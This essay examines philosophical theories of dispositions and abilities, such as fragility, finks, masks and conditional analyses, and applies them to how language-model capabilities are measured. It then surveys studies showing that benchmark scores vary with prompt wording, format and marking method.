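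Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, agrees with much of this. He thinks the sorcerer's glass is not disposed to break when struck, since it is disposed to become tough. But he also thinks it is fragile. If both are true, the analysis went wrong at its first step, which defined "fragile" as "disposed to break when struck". Adding "under standard conditions" doesn't by itself avoid the difficulty. Unless we can say independently which conditions are standard, the definition may be empty, because "standard" may just mean the conditions in which a fragile thing would break if struck.

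David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), raised the problem of Achilles' heels against all analyses of this kind. Suppose we list the right conditions in detail. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, quotes their example: a fall on Earth, from exactly one metre, through ordinary air, onto a surface of a stated hardness. A sturdy concrete block might have one weak corner, so that landing on it at just the right angle and with just the right force sets off a chain reaction that breaks the block. Those conditions may be typical of the ones in which fragile things break, with no sorcerer or packing to exclude. The block satisfies the precise "would" sentence, yet nobody would call it fragile, so passing one precise test isn't enough for fragility. Nor is passing every such test necessary, since a delicate crystal glass could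 survive exactly one such fall and still be fragile.

Defenders could try to make the list even more precise. Turyn objects that if the laws of nature involve chance, two falls can be alike in every detail and end differently, so even a complete list wouldn't guarantee that the glass breaks. He also points out that people ascribe dispositions, in conversation and in science, without specifying every surrounding fact. That objection is weaker, because someone can know that a glass is fragile without being able to give the correct analysis of "fragile".

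### A suitable proportion of cases

Manley and Wasserman concluded that fragility depends on many precise conditions at once. In their account, a C-case is one fully specific way for the stimulus to occur, which settles everything causally relevant to the outcome. For a falling glass, this includes the height, the angle, the floor and the laws of nature. Then:

*A thing is disposed to M in C if and only if it would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases.*

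The concrete block would break in hardly any falls, so it isn't fragile. The packed glass is fragile because it would break in many cases, even though its present situation isn't one of them. A fragile glass near a sorcerer stays fragile for the same reason. The account also explains comparisons. A champagne flute is more fragile than a tumbler if it would break in a greater proportion of cases. The simple analysis can't explain this, because a "would" sentence is either true or false. The proportion required can vary with the context. Hájek mentions rattlesnakes, which we might call disposed to attack when provoked even if they attack less than half the time, because other snakes are so much more docile.

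A proportion of cases is hard to define. Suppose a vase can fall only from a low table or a high shelf, and only onto stone or carpet, which makes four cases. Vase A breaks whenever it lands on stone and vase B whenever it falls from the shelf, so each breaks in two of the four. In a house where 80% of falls end on stone and 30% start from the shelf, A breaks in 80% of its falls and B in 30%. In another house, where only 20% of falls end on stone but 70% start from the shelf, A breaks in 20% of its falls and B in 70%. The vases are the same in both houses. Whether A is more fragile than B depends on how much weight we give each case, and the vases' own properties don't determine those weights.

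Real falls raise a further problem, because there are infinitely many possible heights. In the mathematician's sense, there are as many heights between zero and one metre as between zero and two, since every height in the shorter range can be paired with its double in the longer one, with none left over. Counting heights therefore can't tell us how large a range is, so we have to measure it, and there are several ways to do that. Suppose a glass breaks if it falls from more than a metre, and consider falls of up to two metres. Measured by height, it breaks in half of the range. But the speed at which it hits the floor grows with the square root of the height (ignoring air resistance), so a glass that falls one metre lands at 71% of the top speed. Measured by speed, it breaks in 29% of the range. Height and speed describe the same falls, and neither is obviously the right measure of fragility.

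The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that any standard we choose must be one that ordinary speakers could know, since they understand the word "fragile". This may demand more precision than an ordinary word has. Most people can rank a flute, a tumbler and a brick without any theory, because the flute comes first and the brick last on every sensible weighting. The weights matter when one object is more fragile in some cases and the other is more fragile in others, as with the two vases.

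Vetter found that the account also leaves unclear how specific a case has to be. An object might have a 99% chance of breaking in each type of fall. We then can't say of any type of fall that the object *would* break, because it might not. If we count only cases in which the object would break, its total is zero, although it is plainly fragile. Manley and Wasserman suggested counting the cases in which the object would probably break. Vetter objects that this requires two thresholds, one for how probable breaking has to be in each case and one for how many cases are enough. She proposes instead to treat each case as one complete possible history of the world, including the outcome. The object breaks in 99% of these, so we need only the threshold for how many cases are enough.

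### Dispositions without a stimulus

All of these accounts assume a stimulus, though the word "fragile" doesn't mention one. A glass may break because someone hits it with a spoon, drops it or sings at it, and an old wooden chair may split when someone moves it to a room with a different temperature. Philosophers call a disposition multi-track if it has more than one pair of stimulus and manifestation. Most accept that such dispositions exist, although E. J. Lowe did not. Some variations belong to a different disposition rather than a new track of the same one. For example, "poisonous" usually means poisonous to humans, and a vet who uses it to mean poisonous to dogs is talking about a different disposition.

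Electric charge is the textbook case of a multi-track disposition. An electron is disposed to undergo different forces at different distances from another charge, and doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Someone who knows the other charge, the distance and Coulomb's law can calculate the electron's charge from any of these forces and will get the same answer. As with the tilted coin, we know how the conditions affect the result, so we don't have to single out one distance as the right one. There is no comparable law of breakage that would let us calculate a single number for a chair's fragility.

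Vetter (2014), in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, draws a more radical conclusion from the variety of stimuli and proposes that a disposition is individuated by its manifestation alone. Fragility is the disposition to break, whatever the cause, and it is a kind of possibility, so a fragile vase is one that can break easily. She notes first that words such as "fragile", "soluble" and "transmissible" name what may happen but not what sets it off, and that dictionaries explain them with "capable of" or "easily" and never with "if". Some dispositions also don't seem to have a stimulus. A person may be disposed to stutter, or a talkative person to talk, in any situation.

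A steel bridge can also break, so the account relies heavily on "easily" to distinguish fragile things from others. The packed vase is also a problem, because in one sense it can't break. Vetter answers that "can" is flexible. When we call the vase fragile, we hold its constitution fixed and let its surroundings vary, and in many surroundings it breaks. She doesn't claim to solve the puzzles about finks and masks. She thinks they arise on any account, because a disposition belongs to the object and possibilities also depend on its surroundings.

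This account is closer than the others to how people talk about capabilities, since "She can play the piano" mentions no stimulus either. Harding and Sharadin instead analyse the abilities of language models with a conditional. But this account still has the problem of counting cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Vetter holds that one thing is more disposed to break than another if it would break in more cases, and that a thing is simply disposed to break if it would do so in a large enough share of the relevant cases. Those cases are, if anything, harder to list when no stimulus limits them.

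### When the right stimulus comes and nothing happens

The examples so far relied on outside interference, but Hájek thinks nearly any ordinary glass would serve as an example without it. A glass with a 90% chance of breaking when struck is fragile and disposed to break when struck, but it is false that it would break if struck, because it might not. Hájek calls a disposition minkish (the "mi" stands for "might") when an object has it but might not show it, even if the right stimulus occurs and nothing interferes.

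Some philosophers reply that there is a fact about what the glass would have done, even if nobody can find it out. Hájek answers by supposing that someone actually strikes the glass and it survives by luck. Everybody then knows that it did not break, yet it is still fragile. The example also counts against Lewis's analysis, because nothing can cause a breaking that doesn't happen. When the glass survives, none of its properties combined with the blow to cause a breaking, however long it kept its molecular structure.

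A glass can also be minkishly fragile because the stimulus isn't specific. Suppose that a glass would break if struck almost anywhere, but has a strong spot covering a tenth of its surface. If something struck the glass, the blow might land on that spot. Changing "would break" to "would probably break" doesn't fix the simple analysis, since a blow on the strong spot would probably not break the glass.

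If blows land at random, each of these glasses breaks about nine times in ten. If someone strikes a hundred copies of the first glass in the same place, about 90 will break. If she does the same with the second glass, nearly all or hardly any will break, depending on the place she chose, and repeating the test won't reveal that a different place would give a different result. A score of 90% doesn't show which glass a model resembles. It may be like the first, if random sampling sometimes spoils an answer, or like the second, if it fails whenever the question has a certain form.

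Turyn warns against treating every such failure as a masked success. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails. A mask makes the manifestation less likely or weaker than it would otherwise be, so finding one requires comparing sets of trials with and without the suspected mask. He adds that the proportion account doesn't distinguish masked failures from unlucky ones, although it was never meant to.

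### Does the disposition belong to the glass alone?

Lewis assumed that dispositions are intrinsic, that is, that two things exactly alike in themselves, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. He supported this with the case of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but Lewis says we attribute the disposition to hurt people to the brother, not to Willie.

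Sydney Shoemaker gave an example of a disposition that seems to depend on a thing's surroundings. His key is disposed to open his front door, and it loses this disposition when somebody changes the lock, although nothing has happened to the key. Jennifer McKitrick rejects the reply that the key keeps the only disposition it really had, which was to open locks of a certain type. She lists further dispositions that depend on surroundings, including weight, visibility and vulnerability. A city, for example, may become less vulnerable when someone builds defences outside its borders. Her examples are convincing, and it seems best to say that some dispositions are intrinsic and others are not.

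Hájek goes further and makes the surroundings part of most dispositions. A match in his kitchen is disposed to light, but an identical match in a vacuum isn't. He suggests including the environment in the stimulus, or ascribing the disposition to the match and its environment together. The same choice came up over Model A's score with tools, and no test result will support one description over the other.

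Interference can also come from inside a thing. Choi imagines a triangle with an intrinsic property that would turn it into a rectangle if anyone began to count its corners. It is still a triangle. He then imagines a glass with the microstructure of fragile glass and a further intrinsic property that would remove that microstructure at the first blow. Choi says that this glass is not fragile, and that dispositions differ from properties like triangularity because nothing intrinsic to a thing can be a fink for its own dispositions. Several philosophers reject this claim about finks. Lewis thought that one property could dispose such a glass to break when struck while the other disposed it not to break. Turyn mentions drunkenness, a state of the person that seems to interfere with abilities the person still has.

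The drunkenness example makes Choi's position hard to accept in general. Someone who is too drunk to play the piano tonight can play it tomorrow without learning it again, and the obvious explanation is that she could play it all along. Choi could reply that she lost the ability for a few hours and then regained it. The question matters for language models because training may give a model a tendency to refuse or fail certain tasks, and that tendency is then as much a part of the network as whatever lets the model do them. On Choi's view, such a model lacks the capability until someone removes the tendency, while on his critics' view it has the capability and the tendency masks it from inside the model.

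### Which cases count

An interior designer may say that a television set is disposed to break when dropped, and a builder may deny it. Turyn, following another philosopher, thinks both can be right, because the designer has ordinary rooms in mind and the builder has a construction site. In daily life we rarely notice which conditions we are assuming. People drop glasses from about table height onto household floors, and this shared experience gives "fragile" a fairly steady meaning.

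Evaluators of language models have no comparable set of ordinary cases. If Model A's capability is a disposition, we no longer have to decide which of its four scores is its true level, but someone still has to choose the cases and their weights, just as with an average over test conditions. The theory of dispositions doesn't determine that choice. Nor does it determine whether the reworded template masked an ability in the runs that failed or the standard template mimicked one in the runs that succeeded. To tell masking from mimicking, we would need to know how the model arrived at its answers.

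## A correct sum: when a right answer shows an ability

Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it outputs 57. Harding and Sharadin describe two ways this could happen without any addition. The prompt may have begun with "Whatever I ask, output 57", or it may have asked for a random number between 50 and 60. In both cases the answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add.

A wrong answer is just as inconclusive. A model that can add well would still be wrong about ten times in eleven when told to pick a random number, because it wouldn't be adding. In the earlier multiplication example, a correct eight-digit answer was very strong evidence on the assumption that luck was the only alternative to ability. If the prompt had contained the answer, getting all eight digits right would have shown only that the model can copy.

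### What an account of ability has to explain

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for an account of ability. The first is that the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. A model that always outputs 57 would correctly add only 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, which is less than half a per cent. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws every token at random. It has some chance of producing any answer that a real model produces, but we would say it can do almost nothing.

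The account must also separate competence from performance. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and keeps this ability in a badly lit room. Similarly, solved examples, a different sampling method or even a non-standard tokenizer can raise a model's score, and "jailbreak" prompts can get answers from a model that normally refuses. They hold that in such cases the capability stays the same while the method of eliciting it changes.

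They can hold this because they count only the network as the model, and identify it by its architecture and its parameters (the numbers set in training). On this view, any further training, however slight, produces a different model.

The practitioners' view is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds in *some* test conditions. This view meets both these requirements. But Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy broadly enough to include any rule that turns queries into inputs, even one that writes the correct sum into the prompt. Any model that can copy would then reliably get all 8,100 sums right, and so would count as able to add under the practitioners' view.

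The third requirement is therefore that success by coincidence shouldn't count. Kevin may have memorised which vases are forgeries, or he may be separating battered vases from well-kept ones, which happens to give the right result. McCoy and colleagues found a similar shortcut in BERT, an early language model, on a test of whether one sentence follows from others. BERT tended to accept a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples designed to make this rule fail. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs.

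A shortcut's success is a coincidence only if the shortcut would fail in some possible case. If Kevin's method worked on every vase, Harding and Sharadin would say that he can detect forgeries by that method. By the same reasoning, a model that had memorised all 8,100 sums could add two-digit numbers, though it might fail with three-digit ones.

### Succeeding whenever it tries

Their own analysis adds an "if" to the practitioners' view:

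*A model can do a task if and only if there are test conditions in which the following reliably holds across queries: if its output is best explained by its being directed at the task, the output is correct.*

Harding and Sharadin call such an output a case of the model "trying", without claiming that the model has intentions. A good explanation of an output predicts what the model would have produced if the input had been different, so their behavioural test varies the input. An output is directed at the task if it changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and otherwise stays the same. For the sum, they suggest replacing 23 with 24 and rewording the question.

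The outputs in this table are invented, and its last column adds a second change of numbers:

| What the model does | 23 + 34 | 24 + 34 | "the sum of 23 and 34" | 28 + 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds | 57 | 58 | 57 | 62 |
| Always outputs 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Picks a random number from 50 to 60 | 57 | 52 | 59 | 54 |
| Adds, but always gets ten too many | 67 | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| Adds, but never carries | 57 | 58 | 57 | 52 |

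The model that always outputs 57 fails the first part of the test. The random picker usually passes that part, but its answer stays the same after one rewording only one time in eleven, and through three rewordings only one time in 1,331. The model whose answer is ten too high passes both parts, so it counts as trying to add and failing.

The model that never carries is harder to detect. It passes both parts with the changes Harding and Sharadin suggest, and its answer of 57 is correct. Only a sum that needs a carry, such as 28 + 34, distinguishes it from a model that adds properly. Harding and Sharadin advise evaluators to look for inputs on which the rival explanations predict different outputs, but evaluators can do this only for explanations they have thought of.

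The evaluation protocol applies the test on a larger scale. The evaluator generates many queries and runs them under several sets of conditions. She checks whether the model was trying in each output, using a criterion she registered in advance, and discards the outputs that fail. The model has the ability if and only if its remaining outputs are reliably right under at least one set of conditions.

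Elementary probability shows how this differs from an ordinary score:

P(correct) = P(tries) × P(correct | tries) + P(doesn't try) × P(correct | doesn't try)

An ordinary score estimates the left-hand side. The protocol estimates P(correct | tries), and the last term covers accidental successes. Suppose a model given only the question tries half of the sums and gets 90% of those right. Ignoring accidents, it scores 45%. With two solved examples in the prompt, it tries 90% of the sums and scores 81%, although it is no better at adding. Harding and Sharadin think solved examples work partly this way. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its working, instead raises the model's chance of success when it tries.

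The analysis therefore offers an answer to the third premise of the argument from variation, that no test condition is privileged. For each model, it privileges the conditions in which that model succeeds most, provided the model is trying. Harding and Sharadin accept that comparing models fairly may then require a different prompt for each. By contrast, Liang and colleagues, who built the HELM evaluation framework, deliberately gave all models the same prompts.

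### When only the wording changes

Suppose a model outputs 57 for "What is 23 + 34?" and 56 for "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" Under the second requirement, a change of template can make a model perform worse without affecting its ability. Under the behavioural test, the model wasn't adding, because its output changed when nothing relevant did, so the evaluator must discard even the correct answer. The rewording counts as a change of test conditions in the analysis but as an irrelevant change to the input in the test. If we apply the test strictly, a model that adds flawlessly with one template and badly with another gets no credit for the first, although the analysis requires only that it succeed in *some* conditions.

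Harding and Sharadin can avoid this result because they present the test as only one way to apply the analysis. Under the analysis, the evaluator looks for the best explanation, and can consider all of the answers to the reworded questions to find it. If most are right and the rest are near misses, the model is probably adding and making slips. If the model merely repeats the two numbers when given one wording, it is doing something else in that case, which is little reason to doubt that it added when given the other. So Harding and Sharadin can treat sensitivity to wording as poor performance, but only if the evaluator sometimes overrules the test.

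She has reasons to do so. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that irrelevant content also affects human reasoning. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable, and we don't infer from this that they can't reason. Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models. Work by Kim and colleagues suggests that a model can contain a general mechanism for syllogisms, which its knowledge of the world overrides when the two conflict. That looks more like interference with an ability than the lack of one. But Millière and Buckner also say that when a model passes a benchmark and fails on trivial variations, its success doesn't reflect real competence. The model's behavior can look the same in both cases, so they recommend controlled experiments and studying the network's internal mechanisms.

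It is also not obvious which changes are irrelevant. Harding and Sharadin say that a change to the input is relevant if it alters the query inside it, and irrelevant otherwise. But 24 + 33 is a different query from 23 + 34 and has the same answer, so a model that adds should still output 57. The first part of the test must therefore rely on changes that alter the correct answer, and an evaluator can use these only where she knows how the answer should change. Harding and Sharadin concede that every change may be relevant in tasks such as translation, and that nobody can say exactly how much rewording turns a memorised question into a new one.

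They also restrict the changes to inputs that the model could meet in use. If all its users will write in English, asking for the sum in French is not a fair test. Two evaluators with different users in mind may therefore disagree about whether the same output was an attempt. That disagreement is reasonable if they want to know what the model can do for those users, but awkward if they want to know what it can do in general.

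### What discarding outputs does to the result

An evaluator who may throw away some failures must still count others against a model. The model that never carries gives 52 for 28 + 34 however she words the question, so under the test that answer still counts as a failed attempt. If she gave it all 8,100 pairs, it would be right on only 55% of them.

Discarding answers that change when a question is reworded can still make a weak ability look strong. Suppose a model gives the right sum with probability 0.6 for each wording, independently, and otherwise gives one of 20 equally likely wrong numbers. The evaluator asks each question in two wordings and keeps only the answers that match. Both answers are right with probability 0.6² = 0.36, and both are the same wrong number with probability 0.4²/20 = 0.008. About 98% of the answers she keeps (0.36/0.368) are therefore correct. The model gets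 four sums in ten wrong but looks almost perfect, because its errors usually change with the wording and the evaluator discards them as cases where it wasn't trying.

The same procedure wouldn't help a model that guesses among eleven numbers. The evaluator would keep one answer in eleven, and only one in eleven of those would be correct. So discarding outputs mainly inflates the success rates of models that already have some ability, and she can make the result less misleading by reporting the share she discarded together with both success rates. Harding and Sharadin also warn that the evidence weakens as the number of discarded outputs grows. If only ten remain and all ten are correct, she still can't rule out a much lower true success rate, since a model with a true rate of 74% would get all ten right about one time in twenty.

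When none of a model's outputs pass the test for an attempt, the model never tries. "If it tries, it succeeds" is then literally true of any such model, including UNIFORM. The analysis needs either a minimum number of attempts or a claim about what *would* happen if the model tried.

### Objections to conditional analyses of ability

That second option has a long history. In 1912 G. E. Moore analysed a person's ability to act as what she would do if she chose to, and later philosophers mostly replaced "chose" with "tried". J. L. Austin attacked such analyses in "Ifs and Cans" (1956) with the example of a golfer who misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. The golfer tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried, but we don't conclude that he can't hole short putts. Harding and Sharadin's analysis allows for this case because it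 requires only reliable success.

Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection is more serious. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, retells it with Larry, a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. Larry would succeed in taking one from a bowl if he tried, but he can't try because of his aversion. The conditional is true, yet he isn't able to take a red sweet.

Harding and Sharadin describe a model with Larry's problem. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. They think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability, though it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest a fix from Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires some action that is practically available to the agent and would bring about the result if the agent tried it. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin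 measure availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as that action. Softmax gives every token some probability, so this measure needs a threshold. If training worked almost perfectly, whether the model still counts as having the ability will depend on where we set that threshold. Kittle argues that Mandelkern and colleagues' account doesn't escape Lehrer's objection even for people.

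The verdict also depends heavily on identifying the model with its parameters. If a perfect content filter blocked all hate speech, Harding and Sharadin would say that the model keeps its general ability and the filter masks it. If training stopped the hate speech just as completely, they would say that the ability is gone, though users would see no difference. Elsewhere they suggest that if a little extra training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the model had it all along. A little extra training might also bring back the hate speech in the perfectly trained model, which by their own test would be indirect evidence that the ability was never gone.

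Kittle raises another difficulty for analyses of ability based on trying. We say a particle detector is able to detect the Higgs boson, though it doesn't try to do anything. Harding and Sharadin avoid this by defining trying in terms of explanation, so a thing can try without having a will. But they admit that, with such a minimal notion of trying, the claim that a model which never tries would succeed if it did may be neither definitely true nor definitely false.

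### Rival accounts

Carro and colleagues' framework for evaluations adopts the definition that a system has an ability if it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Others have proposed definitions that don't mention trying.

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) rejects both the conditional analysis and the view that an ability is a kind of possibility. The practitioners' view is a version of the second. She defines an ability as success in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. This resembles Manley and Wasserman's account of fragility, and anyone applying it to language models would again have to choose the situations and their weights.

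In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) treat a capability as a disposition that is more or less likely to show itself depending on the demands of the task. In their arithmetic example, the evaluator first decides what might make a sum hard, such as the number of steps, the number of digits and the need to carry. She then varies these features while keeping the model fixed, and records how the probability of a correct answer changes. The result is a curve, or a value read off it, such as the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds.

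This method would immediately expose a model that never carries, because its success rate would drop from 100% to zero once the units digits needed a carry. An average score of 55% would hide the reason for its errors. Voudouris and colleagues compare such averages to dipping eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, into a cup of tea and reporting a temperature of 62.5 because five of them reacted. They admit that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes a task hard for a language model. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes a related project that rates tasks by their demands on 18 dimensions and builds a profile of each model's abilities from the results.

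*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a minimum probability of success on each query to separate capability from lucky guesses. A threshold of one half would exclude the model that picks a random number, but not the one instructed to output 57, which gets 23 + 34 right every time. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead looks for a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, and treats a single failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis. Applied to a varied group of sums, this method would also expose the model instructed to output 57.

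A model can also fail at a task because it failed at an earlier step. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, measures success on a task with no help, with correct results from the earlier steps, and with false ones. Suppose a model wrongly adds two numbers in a photograph, but gets the sum right when someone types the numbers in. It can add, but it probably has trouble reading the photograph.

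These accounts also disagree about prompt wording. Voudouris and colleagues class sensitivity to phrasing as a confound, meaning that it changes the score without reflecting the capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability only if its average performance over queries and prompts is well above a baseline and stays there under small changes in both. If the two templates that gave the invented Model A its scores of 72 and 48 differed only slightly, the gap would be evidence against the capability under this definition, whereas Voudouris and colleagues would see it as a problem with the test.

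## One benchmark in many wordings

A score gap between two prompt templates may reflect a flaw in the model or in the test, but the distinction matters in practice only if such gaps are common and large. Since 2023, several groups have measured these gaps by keeping the questions the same and changing the wording or layout. The reported gaps range from less than a point to almost the whole scale, partly because the groups scored the answers differently.

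### Small edits, large differences

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts and kept the instructions and solved examples the same. A template might put "Passage:" before a text and "Answer:" after it, and a variant might use capitals, another separator or a new line. They tried ten randomly chosen formats on each of 53 tasks and computed each task's spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

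The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The effect persisted in larger models, with more solved examples, and after training in following instructions. The researchers also compared LLaMA-2-13B with the much bigger LLaMA-2-70B. When one model beat the other by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in another 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant.

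Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead. They had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases and checked them by hand. This left about 240 paraphrases for each task in LMENTRY, a benchmark of simple language exercises, and about 175 for each task in a hard subset of another benchmark, BIG-bench. They tested up to 16 open models on 100 questions per paraphrase, and four OpenAI models on a smaller scale. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of eleven with one wording and ninth with another.

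That is an extreme pair. With 175 wordings there are more than 15,000 pairs, so some will disagree badly even if most agree. A fairer measure is Kendall's W, which compares the rankings from all the wordings at once and runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same ranking every time). It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the hard BIG-bench tasks. So the choice of wording affected the rankings much more on some tasks than on others.

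Some of the edits that changed the scores were tiny:

| Model | Task | Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | write a word without a given letter | "contain" becomes "have" | 81% | 19% |
| Flan-T5-XL | write a word without a given letter | "excludes" becomes "lacks" | 19% | 81% |
| text-davinci-002 | say which of two words rhymes with a third | a comma before the two words becomes a colon | 8% | 85% |
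| GPT-3.5-Turbo | say which of two words is longer | quotation marks added around the words | 4% | 70% |

The 8% and 4% scores must have a cause other than inability. Both tasks offer two options, so a model that couldn't identify rhymes or count letters would still be right about half the time by guessing. The models may have answered in a form that the marking script rejected. Or, without quotation marks, GPT-3.5-Turbo may have interpreted a question about two words as a question about the things they name, in which case the two prompts are different questions.

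### Thousands of versions of each question

Both studies varied one part of the prompt at a time. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied five together. It used six ways of labelling the answer options, seven ways of separating them, six orders, 13 phrasings of the instructions, and prompts with and without solved examples. These combine into 6,552 versions of every question. The study used 7,800 multiple-choice questions and tested open models from three families, with up to eight billion parameters.

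On 100 questions from HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the accuracy of a model called OLMo ranged from 1% to 99%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the 1% can't simply mean that OLMo lacked the ability. One of the six orders of the answer options puts the correct option first in every question. A model that always picked the first option would score 100% with that order and 0% with any order that never put the correct option first. Something similar probably explains OLMo's range, in which case the 99%, like the 1%, is an accident of where the correct option was placed.

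The differences are smaller when scores are averaged over all the other variations. The average for Mistral, a model with seven billion parameters, differed by eight points between phrasings of the instructions. The best labels for the answer options also varied by model. OLMo did best with Greek letters, which came third for Mistral. Adding solved examples narrowed the range of scores, but it usually stayed above 20 points.

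Models got some questions wrong in every version. Habba and colleagues suggest that these questions are inherently hard and mark the real limits of what a model can do. They are more likely to mark a limit than a question the model misses once. But a model would also appear to fail every version of a question whose answer key is wrong, and a model that fails 6,552 short prompts might still succeed if it could write out its working.

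In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and altered the questions as well as the template. Some changes damage the text, for example by giving each word a 50% chance of a typo or by splitting words in two. Others keep the original words and add five quotation marks at each end, a persona or an emotional phrase. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. To check that the most damaging changes left the questions answerable, they had GPT-5 judge 2,400 altered questions, and it rejected only five.

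The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt. The last column gives accuracy for the worst of three kinds of paraphrase.

| Model | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
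| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 45.3 |

Paraphrasing is the closest of these changes to ordinary rewording, and it lowered scores by little more than a point at most for every model except GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look less capable than it is. Romanou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's paraphrases may make questions easier because they standardise the language. Typos in half the words lowered every model's score, but few users make that many. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its average loss from typos and similar damage fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

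A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though two neighbours swapping places was enough to count as a change. In programming tasks, splitting words in the prompt made scores collapse almost completely, because the models copied broken words such as "numbe r" into their code, which then wouldn't run even if its logic was right.

### Hard questions and unstable answers

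A model's mistakes might all fall on the same questions however an evaluator words them, or they might move from question to question as the wording changes. To separate these cases, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the results. They score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings in which the model gets question i right. Then

total variance = variance of the pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over questions

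The variance of the pᵢ is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is zero if rewording never changes whether the model answers a question correctly, and largest if the model answers every question correctly in half the wordings. The researchers call this average's share of the total the model's brittleness.

Suppose a model always gets one question right, always gets another wrong, and gets a third right in half the wordings. Its average is 50% and the total variance is 0.25. Differences between questions contribute 0.167 and the wording contributes 0.083, so its brittleness is about 33%. A model that gets each of the three questions right in half the wordings has the same average but a brittleness of 100%.

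Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits. They ran each version of a question only once, so any random variation between runs counts as an effect of wording.

A model's score can be stable even when its brittleness is 50%. Suppose a model always gets 95 out of 100 questions right and gets each of the other five right in half the wordings. The total variance is 0.0244 and the wording contributes 0.0125, so its brittleness is 51%, but its score is between 95 and 100 with every wording. When a model gets nearly everything right, the total variance is small, so a few questions whose results change with the wording can account for half of it.

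### How much of the variation comes from the marking

The template can also affect the marking, for example when a program rejects a right answer because of its layout. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this effect on marking explains much of the sensitivity others had reported. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) with 12 templates on six benchmarks, and marked the answers in two ways.

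The rigid marking followed common practice. On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator compares the probabilities each open model gives to the permitted answers and takes the highest, rather than letting the model write an answer. But a model that is about to write "The answer is B" puts most of its probability on "The", and the small remainder on the letters may be a poor guide to what it would have written. For the other marking, the researchers let the model answer freely, then gave a second language model the question, the correct answer and the response, and had it judge whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

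On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, rigid marking gave the open model Gemma-2 anything from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. With the judge, its average was 90% and the standard deviation across templates was half a point. The rankings of the models also became more stable. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings from different templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

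| Benchmark | Rigid marking, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The two columns can be compared fairly only for the same four models. Adding three commercial models makes the rankings look more stable, probably because the commercial models stay ahead of the small ones whatever the wording. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the order of the four open models still changed a good deal after the judge removed the marking errors.

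An evaluator doesn't always need a language model as a judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rigid marking used software that recognises when two expressions are equal. The rankings were as stable as with the judge, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

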